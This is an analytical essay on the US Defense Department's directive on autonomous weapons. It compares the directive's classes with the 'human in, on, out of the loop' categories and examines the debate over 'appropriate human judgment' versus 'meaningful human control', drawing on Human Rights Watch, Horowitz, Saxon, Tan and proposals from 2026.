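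Reviewers must now consider the area of an attack as well as its duration. This matters for a patrolling drone, which might finish on time but fly far from where its commander expected it to fight. For weapons that use AI, reviewers also check that they are consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI. Before any weapon under review enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

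The waiver became broader. Any one of the four officials involved can now request it, and the clause no longer makes an exception for the legal review. Another part of the directive, which the waiver clause does not mention, still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. However, a waiver can now remove the senior officials' duty to check that lawyers have completed the review. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces Section 1061 of a defence bill, which contains a notification requirement for such waivers.

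### The order to update the directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another update to the directive. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and called for annual reviews afterwards. "Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

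It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the January 2023 text is the latest version whose contents are certain.

The order does not prescribe new definitions or exemptions. It requires the update to be consistent with a broader policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers, which could be a reason to shorten the senior review. The same policy requires military AI to be reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. This is looser than requiring a person to select each target, since someone could correct a weapon after it had selected the wrong target.

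CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* welcomed the annual review, calling it the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the 2012 text had a five-year deadline until officials removed it in 2017. CSIS also wanted the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. It argued that people still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, while the decision to strike may come from a program that combines sensor data and assigns targets to hundreds of drones.

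The 2023 text already covers part of this. If a program selects a truck and a drone attacks it without further intervention by an operator, the program and the drone together fit the definition of an autonomous weapon system. Coverage is less clear when the military buys the program separately and later connects it to many kinds of drones. The directive does not apply to systems that "are not weapon systems", so the program's developers might argue that it needs no review. Naming such software in the definition would rule out that argument. But CSIS's proposed wording refers to any "agent" that can select and engage targets, so officials would still have to decide whether a program that sends orders to a drone is itself engaging the target.

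Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wanted clearer definitions but favoured an update over a complete rewrite. The 2023 directive requires rigorous testing of AI in weapons and sets conditions for its use, but leaves detailed testing methods to other guidance. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* was therefore only partly right to report that the directive did not cover the use of AI or specific ways to test it.

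## Do the directive's classes match the loop categories?

The directive never mentions a loop, but many readers treat its terms as the official names for in, on and out of the loop. The terms match well for a drone whose crew approves every shot, but less well for a missile that finds its target after launch, because the loop categories depend on who orders the use of force and the directive's classes depend on who selects the target. The word "autonomous" makes the matching harder still, since the Pentagon applies it both to weapons with a human on the loop and to those with the human out of it.

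### The case for a match

In its April 2013 review of the directive, Human Rights Watch matched "human in the loop" with "semi-autonomous," "human on the loop" with "human-supervised autonomous," and "human out of the loop" with "autonomous." But it added that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" also includes human-supervised systems.

The definitions have a lot in common. In both schemes, the most tightly controlled weapons attack only what a person has chosen. Both divide the rest by whether an operator can stop them. Human Rights Watch's supervisor can override the robot, and the Pentagon's can end an engagement, which is nearly the same power.

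Neither scheme classifies weapons by technical sophistication, either. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the directive's definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on how sophisticated the weapon is. CSIS likewise calls the Pentagon's definition functional. Under the directive, a crude gun that fires at anything warm is therefore autonomous, while a drone with excellent image recognition is semi-autonomous if a person must choose among the targets it finds.

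The pairing of the directive's classes with the loop categories has lasted. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2019) gives "human in the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous weapons. The March 2026 edition pairs all three loop terms with the directive's classes, as does the service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), updated that April. Human Rights Watch (2023) still gave remotely operated armed drones as an example of semi-autonomous weapons when it reviewed the reissued directive.

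Tan was more cautious in July 2026. He wrote that human in the loop "roughly" matches the semi-autonomous class and that human on the loop is closest to the supervised one. He did not pair "out of the loop" with any class, because he described the academic debate as using only the other two terms.

Respectable sources match the directive's classes to the loop categories, but most don't test the match on difficult weapons. The Congressional Research Service also dropped Human Rights Watch's qualification. Its analysts wrote that the directive "contrasts" autonomous weapons with supervised ones, although the directive counts every supervised weapon as autonomous.

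### Three separate boxes, or two classes and a subset

The three loop categories do not overlap. For example, a weapon whose operator can override it cannot also be one that works without any human interaction, so no weapon is both "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The directive, by contrast, has two main classes, one of which contains a smaller class.

If "on the loop" matched the directive's human-supervised autonomous weapons exactly, "out of the loop" could match only the autonomous weapons that are not human-supervised. The directive counts human-supervised weapons as autonomous, so if "autonomous" meant the same as "out of the loop", every on-the-loop weapon would also be out of the loop, which Human Rights Watch's definitions rule out.

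| What the person can do | Loop category | Place in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which targets the weapon attacks | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Stop a weapon that selects its own targets | On the loop | Autonomous, in the human-supervised subclass |
| Neither, once the weapon is running | Out of the loop | Autonomous, outside that subclass |

This correction changes how many weapons a rule covers. Congress requires the Pentagon to report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems. If officials apply the directive's definition of "autonomous", a supervised gun that can kill people belongs in that report. Someone who thinks "autonomous" means "out of the loop" would expect the report to omit it.

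Human Rights Watch's term "fully autonomous weapon" matches the directive's unsupervised autonomous weapons better than "out of the loop" does, because it also covers on-the-loop weapons with ineffective supervision. A weapon with a stop button that nobody could press in time would not count as supervised under either Human Rights Watch's test or the directive's.

The tests still differ on when the operator must be able to intervene. Human Rights Watch's test is whether the operator can override the decision to fire before the shot, while the Pentagon's definition allows some damage before the operator intervenes. The Pentagon's definition also describes how the weapon is designed, whereas Human Rights Watch's depends partly on how many weapons one person has to watch.

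The two schemes cover different sets of weapons. Human Rights Watch classified unmanned robots, including the X-47B, an experimental Navy jet that it described as having a human on the loop. The Department of Defense excluded unarmed drones from its directive, so the X-47B prototype had no class there. The directive does apply to weapons on crewed aircraft and ships. It therefore covers a missile fired from a crewed fighter, while the loop scheme covers that missile only if the missile itself counts as a robot.

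### Commanding the force and selecting the target

Fixing the subset problem would still leave a more basic mismatch between semi-autonomous weapons and weapons with a human in the loop. A weapon with a human in the loop needs a human command both to select a target and to deliver force. A semi-autonomous weapon needs a person only to select the target, and its software may decide when to fire.

This often makes no difference. A drone crew that picks out a truck and fires at it, or approves an attack that software has suggested, has made both decisions. If a weapon selects the truck and fires without approval, no one would call it semi-autonomous or say it had a human in the loop.

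The directive's classes and the loop categories may not match when a person selects the target and the machine decides when to attack it, as with Wittes's hovering robot. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do this, but whether a human is in the loop depends on whether selecting the target counts as the command to fire.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack by small quadcopters on airfields deep inside Russia, came close to this case. According to Tan, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. Each drone's software could adjust its course after it lost the radio signal, identify and rank targets, and detonate on impact. By the Pentagon's definition, the drones were semi-autonomous as long as they attacked only aircraft in the groups the operators had chosen. But nobody could command or stop a drone that had lost its signal, so "human in the loop"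 poorly describes its last few seconds.

The Pentagon would still call a drone semi-autonomous if an operator had picked out a particular target, such as a truck, before the link failed. People tend to assume that a drone without a working link must be autonomous. Tan recounts a dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone used in Libya. Some analysts considered it fully autonomous because it reportedly attacked convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection to an operator. The manufacturer disputes this. A missing link shows that no one could have approved or stopped the attack at the end, but not who selected the target.

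The Pentagon sensibly bases its classes on target selection, the decision that most affects whether the weapon hits a fighter or a shopkeeper. But the moment of firing matters too. A truck may be alone on the road when the crew selects it and beside a school bus when the missile arrives. A person who has to command the shot has a chance to notice the bus, while someone who only selected the truck half an hour earlier has to rely on the software to wait.

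### Five weapons in both schemes

The table below applies both schemes to five examples. The drones in the last row select their own targets and fire unless the operator stops them. The last column treats each weapon as if a US programme had proposed it under the 2012 text.

| Weapon | Loop category | Directive's class | Human Rights Watch's ban | Approval in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper firing a laser-guided missile | In | Drone: semi-autonomous. Missile: excluded | No | Ordinary |
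| Missile that locks on after launch | In, if the launch counts as the command | Semi-autonomous, with suitable procedures | Probably not | Ordinary |
| Phalanx in automatic mode, on a crewed ship | On | Human-supervised autonomous | No, as an automatic defence | Ordinary |
| Harpy | Out | Autonomous, unsupervised | Probably | Senior officials |
| A dozen armed drones under one operator | On, or out in practice | Human-supervised autonomous, if the override works | Depends on the workload | Senior officials |

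The Reaper is clearly a semi-autonomous weapon system under the directive, because its crew selects the target, gives the command to fire and keeps a laser pointed at the target until the missile hits. But the missile has no class, because the directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually and gives laser-guided ones as an example. In 2023 the Department of Defense made the directive's coverage of such drones more explicit by mentioning remotely operated armed platforms in the opening statement of purpose.

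"In the loop" covers some closely controlled weapons that "semi-autonomous" does not, such as missiles under continuous human guidance. The difference is harmless in practice because nobody is worried that such missiles will choose their own targets.

A missile that locks on after launch is much harder to place in the loop scheme. The crew selects a tank and fires, and the missile's seeker looks for the tank later. The crew is in the loop if the launch counts as the human command, but out of the loop if the command has to come when the missile locks on to a particular vehicle, because by then nobody can give or withhold it. Neither reading puts a human on the loop, so a small change in the definition moves the missile from one end of the scheme to the other.

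The Pentagon's answer is clearer, although it depends on the crew's procedures. The Congressional Research Service matched the directive's classes to the loop categories and listed "fire and forget" missiles among the weapons with a human in the loop. That is accurate if the phrase means that a person chose the target, but it may surprise readers who picture someone watching the missile all the way to the target. A treaty that required a "human in the loop" without defining the phrase could be read as allowing these missiles or as prohibiting a large part of many armies' existing stock.

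Phalanx in automatic mode fits both "on the loop" and the directive's human-supervised class well, because the gun fires by itself and the crew can stop it. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute, so a sailor who takes two seconds to react will stop it 150 rounds late. Over an empty sea, the damage from those rounds might be acceptable, and the gun would still count as supervised under the directive. If the gun had mistaken an airliner for a missile, two seconds could be far too long to prevent unacceptable damage.

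Phalanx counts as autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, but Human Rights Watch calls it automatic. In its 2013 review, Human Rights Watch compared automatic defences such as Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome with the weapons in the directive's supervised class that armed forces use for local defence.

Iron Dome does not belong in that group if *Losing Humanity* described it correctly. According to that report, the Israeli system recommends a response and the operator must decide at once whether to give the command to fire. However little time the operator has, that decision puts a human in the loop and makes the system a semi-autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch had grouped the three systems by their shared function of shooting down incoming munitions, which matches neither the loop categories nor the Pentagon's classes.

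Harpy is easy to classify under both sets of definitions. It attacks a radar without a further command and has no evident supervisor, so it is out of the loop and belongs among the directive's unsupervised autonomous weapons. Tan also considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

Human Rights Watch's 2013 review paraphrases the directive in a way that could put Harpy in the wrong class. It describes semi-autonomous weapons as attacking specific targets "or types of targets" that an operator has selected. Enemy radars are a type of target, so this wording would make Harpy semi-autonomous. Matching semi-autonomous weapons with the in-the-loop category would then class Harpy as having a human in the loop, even though it searches for targets by itself. The directive's own phrase, "specific target groups", is narrower, and since 2023 the directive has excluded general classes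 of target.

The directive lets autonomous weapons carry out some electronic attacks through the ordinary process, but this exemption covers only non-lethal, non-kinetic force. Harpy carries an explosive warhead, so it would have needed the approval of senior officials, even though the 2012 glossary counts anti-radiation weapons, which home in on radar signals, as a form of electronic attack.

In 2013, Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons could exercise an "appropriate" level of human judgment. Suppose the weapons are drones, and each selects a target every ten minutes on average. The operator then has to check an attack every fifty seconds on average. If the attacks come at random, about a quarter will follow the previous one within fifteen seconds, so the operator may have almost no time to check some attacks even with plenty of time for most.

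Human Rights Watch would have to decide whether this supervision is so limited that the drones are effectively out of the loop. Under the directive, the manufacturer could argue that every drone has an override that works when engineers test that drone alone. A reviewer could reply that the weapon is the whole group, and that its design does not let one person stop it in time. The 2012 text does not settle who is right. Offensive drones that select their own targets would need senior approval in either case, so the officials would have to consider the question about human judgment even if they never agreed on the label.

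Both schemes also overlook operators who approve attacks without time to check them. If the same drones waited for the operator's approval, they would be semi-autonomous and have a human in the loop, even though the operator would have no more time to check each attack. Human Rights Watch treats a rushed supervisor as effectively absent but has no similar category for an operator who only has time to click "yes". Requiring approval makes a drone safer when the operator is distracted, but not much safer when the operator approves everything.

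The directive and Human Rights Watch differ less in the rules they set for these weapons than in how they label them. The three weapons that could go through ordinary approval are ones that Human Rights Watch did not want to ban, while Harpy and the dozen drones, which its ban would or might cover, needed senior approval. A large difference remains, because senior officials could approve weapons that the ban would prohibit.

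### Did the Pentagon go beyond "out of the loop"?

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compared the two schemes in a post on the Duck of Minerva blog within days of the directive's release. She concluded that the Pentagon had imagined a level of autonomy beyond Human Rights Watch's out-of-the-loop category.

Carpenter thought that Human Rights Watch measured autonomy by how much humans are involved in selecting targets, so a weapon is out of the loop once it can select them without human input. She thought the Pentagon measured it by how much power humans have to intervene. On her reading, because the directive mentions that power only for supervised weapons, it must also allow for autonomous weapons that no one can stop. These would be a stage beyond the end of Human Rights Watch's scale.

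This misreads Human Rights Watch's scale. Its on-the-loop weapons can already select targets by themselves, and they differ from out-of-the-loop weapons in that an operator can override them. A weapon that nobody can stop is therefore already classed as out-of-the-loop. Carpenter also had the Pentagon's scheme partly backwards, because its main division is based on who selects the target. The power to intervene only distinguishes the supervised subclass.

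Human Rights Watch's wording is, if anything, more extreme than the Pentagon's. Its out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input or interaction, while the Pentagon's autonomous weapon needs no further intervention once someone has activated it. Taken literally, Human Rights Watch's definition would exclude Harpy, since people decide where to send it. Human Rights Watch probably meant that the weapon needs no human input after launch. In that case, its out-of-the-loop category covers the same weapons as the Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons that operate without human supervision.

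Carpenter was right that the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to have a working override. Designers must give operators clear procedures for switching functions off, but operators cannot switch off a munition that is out of contact. The Pentagon had therefore created a procedure through which senior officials could approve a weapon that nobody could recall, which campaigners wanted to prohibit.

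Carpenter also noticed that the directive treats weapons differently depending on their targets, a distinction the loop categories don't make. She summarised the policy as letting machines target machines and "men target men", because supervised defences could not select humans as targets without senior approval. This is a little too neat, since officials could approve exceptions. She doubted that the policy would protect civilians reliably, because an attack on a generator, for example, could kill dialysis patients. Still, the type of target affects which weapons need senior approval, even though a supervised gun that shoots at missiles and one that shoots at people are both on the loop.

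### When the pairing misleads

Pairing the directive's classes with the loop categories is harmless as a first explanation of a familiar weapon in ordinary use. For example, a Reaper is semi-autonomous, and its crew is in the loop. The pairing is also harmless for a ship's gun whose crew can really stop it, as long as the reader knows that the Pentagon calls the gun autonomous.

Equating the directive's classes with the loop categories becomes risky when a weapon can do more than its users let it do. Tan's example is the Altius, a family of drones made by the American company Anduril. Anduril marketed it as having an operator on the loop, and Tan writes that it can carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, which would put a human in the loop. Both descriptions could be accurate,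 because the first may describe what the drone can do and the second how it is used.

Pairing "in the loop" with "semi-autonomous" would make the Altius semi-autonomous whenever its operators approve every attack. But under the 2023 text, a US programme that bought the Altius could need senior approval if the drone had an autonomous mode, even if soldiers planned to leave that mode switched off. A contractor who took "in the loop" to mean "exempt" could miss this requirement.

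A long delay between the human decision and the attack causes a different kind of mistake. Tan describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. The swarm seems semi-autonomous at launch because a person has selected a specific group. When it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At 40 kilometres an hour, a tank could be 13 kilometres away by then, and the drones may have to decide which of the tanks they find belonged to the original formation.

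Tan thinks that letting the drones search would arguably break the chain of human judgment. This is hard to dispute if other tanks are in the area, since the software would then select which ones to attack. The search is easier to justify if the drones can recognise the same vehicles. The term "human in the loop" does not capture this distinction, because in both cases the commander gave an order but took no part in the search.

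Equating the directive's classes with the loop categories matters most when someone uses the match to interpret a restriction. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service explained the dispute to Congress by equating the directive's autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop" and "full autonomy". A drone that selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it is autonomous under the directive. A restriction based on that definition would therefore cover the drone, but a restriction on out-of-the-loop weapons would not, because the operator is on the loop. Under Human Rights Watch's definition of "fully autonomous", the answer would depend on whether the operator had enough time to intervene. Drafters would do better to specify which decision a person must make,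 and how soon before the attack, than to rely on either set of labels.

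## Why the directive says "human judgment" and not "human in the loop"

Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive for its 2023 reissue, says the Pentagon left out the word "loop" on purpose. He explained why in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), a War on the Rocks article published when he was a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. The 2012 text already lacked the word, but he did not claim to have worked on it, so his reasons are good evidence of what officials thought in 2023 and weaker evidence of what the drafters thought in 2012.

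But both versions have the same key sentence, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 text also supports some of Horowitz's reasons.

### How the 2012 text came about

Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon official, led the working group that drafted the directive. It is unclear when the group started. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) traces the policy to the growth of unmanned systems during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A 25-year Pentagon plan from 2005 did not aim at lethal autonomy. It gave unmanned aircraft the "dull, dirty, or dangerous" missions, such as flying a fixed route for hours to collect signals. In 2007 the Pentagon extended its planning to all unmanned systems. As the technology improved, people began to ask which actions a machine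 should perform. Deveraux describes the directive as an attempt to reach a shared understanding.

This is a later summary, not a drafter's recollection, but it fits the plans of 2009. The Air Force and the Pentagon had both postponed the decision on lethal autonomy until leaders had examined the legal questions, so they still needed a policy.

The drafters' stated purpose was the narrower one of reducing the chance and consequences of failures that make a weapon hit something nobody meant to attack. Their glossary lists possible causes, including coding errors, jamming, decoys, enemy infiltration of the supply chain and human error. In its 2013 review, Human Rights Watch noted Sharkey's objection that most of these causes were outside the developers' control and showed "the weakness of the whole enterprise".

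That list may help to explain the wording. A human command gives little protection against a decoy that fools the operator as well as the weapon, or against software that puts the wrong icon on a screen. Drafters who were mainly worried about failures had more reason to write rules about testing and design than about who gives the final command. This is an inference, because the drafters did not connect the list to the wording in the directive.

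There is no sign that *Losing Humanity* influenced the directive's text. Human Rights Watch published it two days before Carter signed the directive, far too little time for a large department to agree on definitions and assign duties to its offices. Human Rights Watch mentioned the two dates in its review without claiming any influence. News of the report could have affected when the Pentagon released the directive, but there is no evidence of that either.

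The Defense Science Board's July 2012 study, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, is a more plausible influence. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, cited it in a note on the directive published the week after the directive was issued. The board advised the Pentagon to stop classifying systems by levels of autonomy. It thought such scales wrongly suggest that a machine operates at one level throughout a mission, when the division of work between people and computers can change from one task to the next.

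The same criticism applies to the loop categories. The directive has no numbered scale, and its standard of judgment applies to every weapon it covers, which is consistent with the board's advice. But the drafters did sort weapons into classes, and they had only four months to use the study if they first saw it when it was published. Nobody involved has said on record that the drafters used it, so the connection is a guess.

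### Weapons that would fail an in-the-loop rule

Horowitz objects to loop language mainly because it implies constant human oversight, which even ordinary weapons do not have. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to recognise its target. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot launches the missile. The missile then turns on its seeker, looks for a target and attacks, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz points out that people make the same decisions when they fire an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, and the new missile differs only in having a more advanced seeker.

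The comparison holds if the pilot has chosen a particular aircraft and the seeker only has to find it again. It is weaker if the pilot fires into an area and the software chooses which aircraft to attack, because a smarter seeker then makes a decision that a person used to make.

Phalanx breaks an in-the-loop rule more clearly. According to Horowitz, a person normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a human can track. In the two years before his article, the Navy had used it in the Red Sea to protect ships from missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. In automatic mode no one approves each shot, but Horowitz still finds human judgment in the commander's decision to use the gun to defend the ship and the operator's decision to switch modes.

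This reason is documented for 2023. For 2012 it is a strong inference, because the drafters let supervised guns like Phalanx go through ordinary approval and counted some missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous. An unqualified rule requiring a human in the loop would have contradicted how they treated the guns, and perhaps how they treated the missiles.

But the drafters could have written such a rule and listed exceptions to it, as the Berlin statement had done in 2010. Phalanx therefore explains why the Pentagon did not want a strict rule, but only partly why it avoided the word altogether.

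The US government does use the phrase for nuclear weapons. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the government to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on starting and ending nuclear weapons use. Horowitz found the phrase awkward even there, but thought it arguably made sense because nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive.

### Judgment before the trigger

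Horowitz defines appropriate human judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force. The person who decides need not be the one who fires. Legal scholar Dan Saxon gives the example of a bombing mission in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016). Planners often choose the targets beforehand and load the coordinates into the aircraft's computer. Near the target, the pilot checks that the bombs have the right coordinates and seem to be working, then drops them. An Italian air force general told Saxon that the pilot's superiors and the officer who approved the mission are responsible for bombing the correct target.

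The pilot is in the loop by any definition, but the planners made most of the judgments that determine whether the attack is lawful. A rule about whether the pilot is in the loop would not cover those judgments.

The 2012 text directly supports this reason by referring to the judgment of "commanders and operators". A commander is often far from the weapon and may have finished making decisions before anyone fires.

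Horowitz applies the idea to a much harder case. The Air Force is developing uncrewed jets to fly with piloted fighters, and the fighters' pilots oversee the use of force. He imagines a second generation that a commander could send to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. The jets would identify the bombers and launch missiles at them without a person approving the strike. Horowitz argues that the commander exercises human judgment by deciding to send the jets, and is accountable for the result.

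A commander can make that decision well if nothing else in the area looks like a bomber. But someone who approves a mission in the morning cannot know what will be in the sky that afternoon, and the directive does not specify how long before an attack the judgment can be made.

Saxon, who also studied the drafting, writes in *A human touch* (Saxon, 2016) that the drafters defined autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets because they wanted to focus on "lethality". They saw lethality as the most critical aspect of autonomy and thought it was where both human judgment and the law of war apply. His account explains the classes better than it explains the standard, because the drafters sorted weapons by a decision close to the moment of attack but set a standard that people can meet partly through much earlier decisions.

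### A flexible amount, and a phrase with two meanings

The 2012 text requires appropriate "levels" of judgment, in the plural, which suggests that the drafters did not have a single amount in mind. The US government said so explicitly in an August 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. This explanation dates from 2018, but the plural makes it reasonable to infer that the drafters had the same reason in 2012.

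As a rule of thumb, Horowitz suggests that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly on a "cleaner" battlefield. Software can recognise a warship or a bomber much more reliably than it can tell whether a particular person is a combatant. An autonomous tank could meet many kinds of targets and surroundings, so he expects it to need a lot of human oversight and a narrow mission unless AI improves substantially. Saxon agrees that a standard suited to ground combat may be unworkable at sea or in the air.

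Horowitz also thinks "human in the loop" confuses people because it has two meanings. In the tactical sense, a person approves the individual shot. In the operational sense, someone approves the mission and sends the forces, as happens in every military attack. An official who says there will always be a human in the loop may mean the operational sense and leave listeners believing the tactical one.

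In June 2015 Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Harpy, told Saxon by email that a person is always "in the loop" when its weapons acquire targets, and that its current systems did not have the loitering mode. Its promotional material, however, described a weapon that "operates autonomously" and loiters for many hours while it finds and attacks radars. If "in the loop" can describe that weapon, a rule that used the phrase without defining it would prohibit very little.

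The record of Horowitz's complaint about the two meanings dates from 2023. Marra and McNeil published a similar complaint in May 2012, so the drafters could have known about it, but it is uncertain whether they did.

### Why the United States prefers "judgment" to "control"

In Geneva, campaigners favoured "meaningful human control", the main alternative to the American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Scharre called the American phrase a centrepiece of the US position there. In his 2023 commentary, he wrote that it would have been "very significant" if the Pentagon had changed the phrase when it reissued the directive.

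The United States opposed the word "control" for much the same reason that it avoided the phrase "in the loop". Horowitz writes that "control" implies an unrealistic level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. A person who fires an artillery shell has made a judgment about the target but cannot control the shell once it leaves the barrel.

A 2018 US working paper, which Deveraux quotes, described how a commander could exercise judgment without supervising the weapon. The weapon would operate only within fixed geographic boundaries, such as those of an enemy headquarters complex. Since the whole complex is a lawful target, the paper compared the attack to artillery fire on an area. The commander has judged the area as a whole beforehand, so it matters less which building or vehicle the software selects.

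The example is persuasive because it assumes that everything inside the boundary is a lawful target and remains one until the weapon stops. If a column of refugees were on the road past the headquarters, the weapon would have to avoid attacking them with no person watching, and the example does not show whether it could.

How much "control" would require depends on its definition. Sharkey proposed a strict one, under which the person in charge would need full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since the attack was planned, active mental participation in the attack, enough time to deliberate and a quick way to call it off.

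Saxon objected that the law of war does not require full awareness, and that commanders rarely have it. Requiring the ability to react to any change would rule out artillery and any missile that its crew cannot redirect in flight. Phalanx fires too quickly for anyone to take an active mental part in each engagement. These are fair criticisms of Sharkey's list as a description of existing law, but they are weaker against it as a proposal for new law, since a treaty is meant to require something the law does not yet require.

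In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz, who later oversaw the reissue, proposed a much looser definition of meaningful human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon is well designed and tested, with properly trained operators.

Both the AIM-120 and Phalanx can pass this test. The test is close to what Horowitz later called human judgment, which suggests these two officials objected less to the word "control" than to the constant supervision others read into it. Saxon thought the three parts raised more questions than they answered, including how much an operator has to know.

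### One operator and a dozen weapons

The best-known objection to the Pentagon's standard is that nobody can tell what it requires. Human Rights Watch made this point in 2013 when it asked about one operator with a dozen on-the-loop weapons. It welcomed the reference to human judgment and admitted that the appropriate level was hard to define at that stage, but it thought the Pentagon would have to define it if it wanted more autonomy in its weapons. Ten years later, Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for reissuing the standard without clarifying it.

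The answer depends on the mission. Suppose a commander sends the dozen weapons to attack warships in an empty stretch of sea for one hour. On Horowitz's reading, the commander has already made most of the necessary judgments, and it may not matter much that the operator cannot check every attack. If the same weapons are searching a town for armed trucks, the commander cannot judge the targets in advance, so the operator has to, and one person probably cannot do that for twelve weapons at once.

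A flexible standard allows both answers, which is its main advantage over a fixed limit on weapons per operator. But a commander who wanted to save staff could also call the second arrangement appropriate, and an outsider would have no text to cite against that claim. The need for flexibility is a good reason not to set a single limit, but it does not explain why the Pentagon has not published worked examples for the kinds of missions it expects.

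The sentence is also weak because it is a rule about design, requiring that weapons "allow" commanders and operators to exercise judgment. A designer could meet this requirement with an excellent display and a reliable stop button, and a tired operator could still ignore both. A separate clause requires people who authorise or operate the weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, but it repeats the problematic word "appropriate", which Deveraux counts nearly two dozen times in the short directive.

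Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, accepted part of the criticism. In April 2021 CNAS published his seven principles for using weapons with autonomous functions, which he meant as a supplement to the directive. He thought existing policies were "not specific enough" about the connection between a person's decision to use such a weapon and what the weapon does next. In his view, people exercise appropriate judgment if the steps that lead to the weapon's use are "tied directly to a deliberate human decision" to make a lawful attack.

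Work's test gives a clearer answer than the directive does. The dozen weapons could pass if each was carrying out a particular lawful attack that someone had deliberately ordered, but they would probably fail if someone had sent them on a general patrol to look for targets. It is unclear how to apply the word "directly", since a weapon that searches for ten hours is much less closely tied to the original decision than one that searches for ten minutes.

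The 2023 reissue makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. Scharre expected this to help settle how safe a weapon has to be, but he noted that testing now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, where the 2012 text had required it to "ensure" this. Even a precise reliability threshold would not answer Human Rights Watch's question, because a weapon can work exactly as its designers intended while its operator has no time to think.

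Saxon goes further, arguing that weapons will become so fast that the standard will eventually be "ineffective and irrelevant", however well officials define it. Speed gives armies an advantage, so each will be under pressure to leave people less time to think. His example is an American anti-ship missile that can fly hundreds of miles after release, then identify and destroy a target without human oversight. The United States classes it as semi-autonomous, and Saxon thinks the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is losing its meaning.

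His remedy is to design weapons as partners for people and to slow them down enough for a person to reason and apply the law while the weapons operate. This would protect human judgment better than any choice of adjective, but it would give up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. It could not work for Phalanx, which has seconds to stop a missile. It is more realistic for weapons that search for targets over a wide area, where waiting a minute for an answer may do little harm if the link to the operator works.

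### Two proposals from 2026

Brennan Deveraux wants to keep "appropriate human judgment" and spell out what it means. He thinks the directive explains how to develop an autonomous weapon but gives commanders little guidance on when they may use one. He would have the Pentagon list the steps that a unit must complete before it activates the weapon, under four headings:

- Certification: operators take a formal course with simulated missions and receive a recorded qualification, like the soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes.
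- Authority: the rank of the commander who can approve an attack depends on the weapon and the theatre. A joint task force or division might control weapons that go deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones.
- Restrictions: planners set flight paths, areas of attack, permitted targets and how long the weapon can operate without contacting a person.
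- Accountability: the unit reports and investigates unintended attacks, and the findings go into a shared record, as they do for aviation accidents.

This is the most practical reply to the charge of vagueness. An investigator could check whether the operator of the dozen weapons had the qualification, who approved the mission and what time limit the planners set. Deveraux gives no maximum number of weapons per operator, but a commander who had to write down each mission's limits would find it harder to approve an absurd mission.

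Deveraux's argument about the loop is less convincing. He says a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where to use it, and he wants the Pentagon to redefine the loop to include all of this. By that definition, no weapon could be outside human control. Schmitt and Thurnher's similar argument in 2013 had the same drawback. Deveraux's four headings would work just as well without the redefinition.

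In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the term "loop" entirely. One of the four faults he finds in it is that people can draw the loop wherever they like. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, and on it if the loop covers only speed and distance. The same problem arises with the Air Force's planned uncrewed jets. A former Air Force secretary compared the fighter pilot who directs them to someone calling plays in football, and DiNapoli doubts that calling a play puts a person in the loop.

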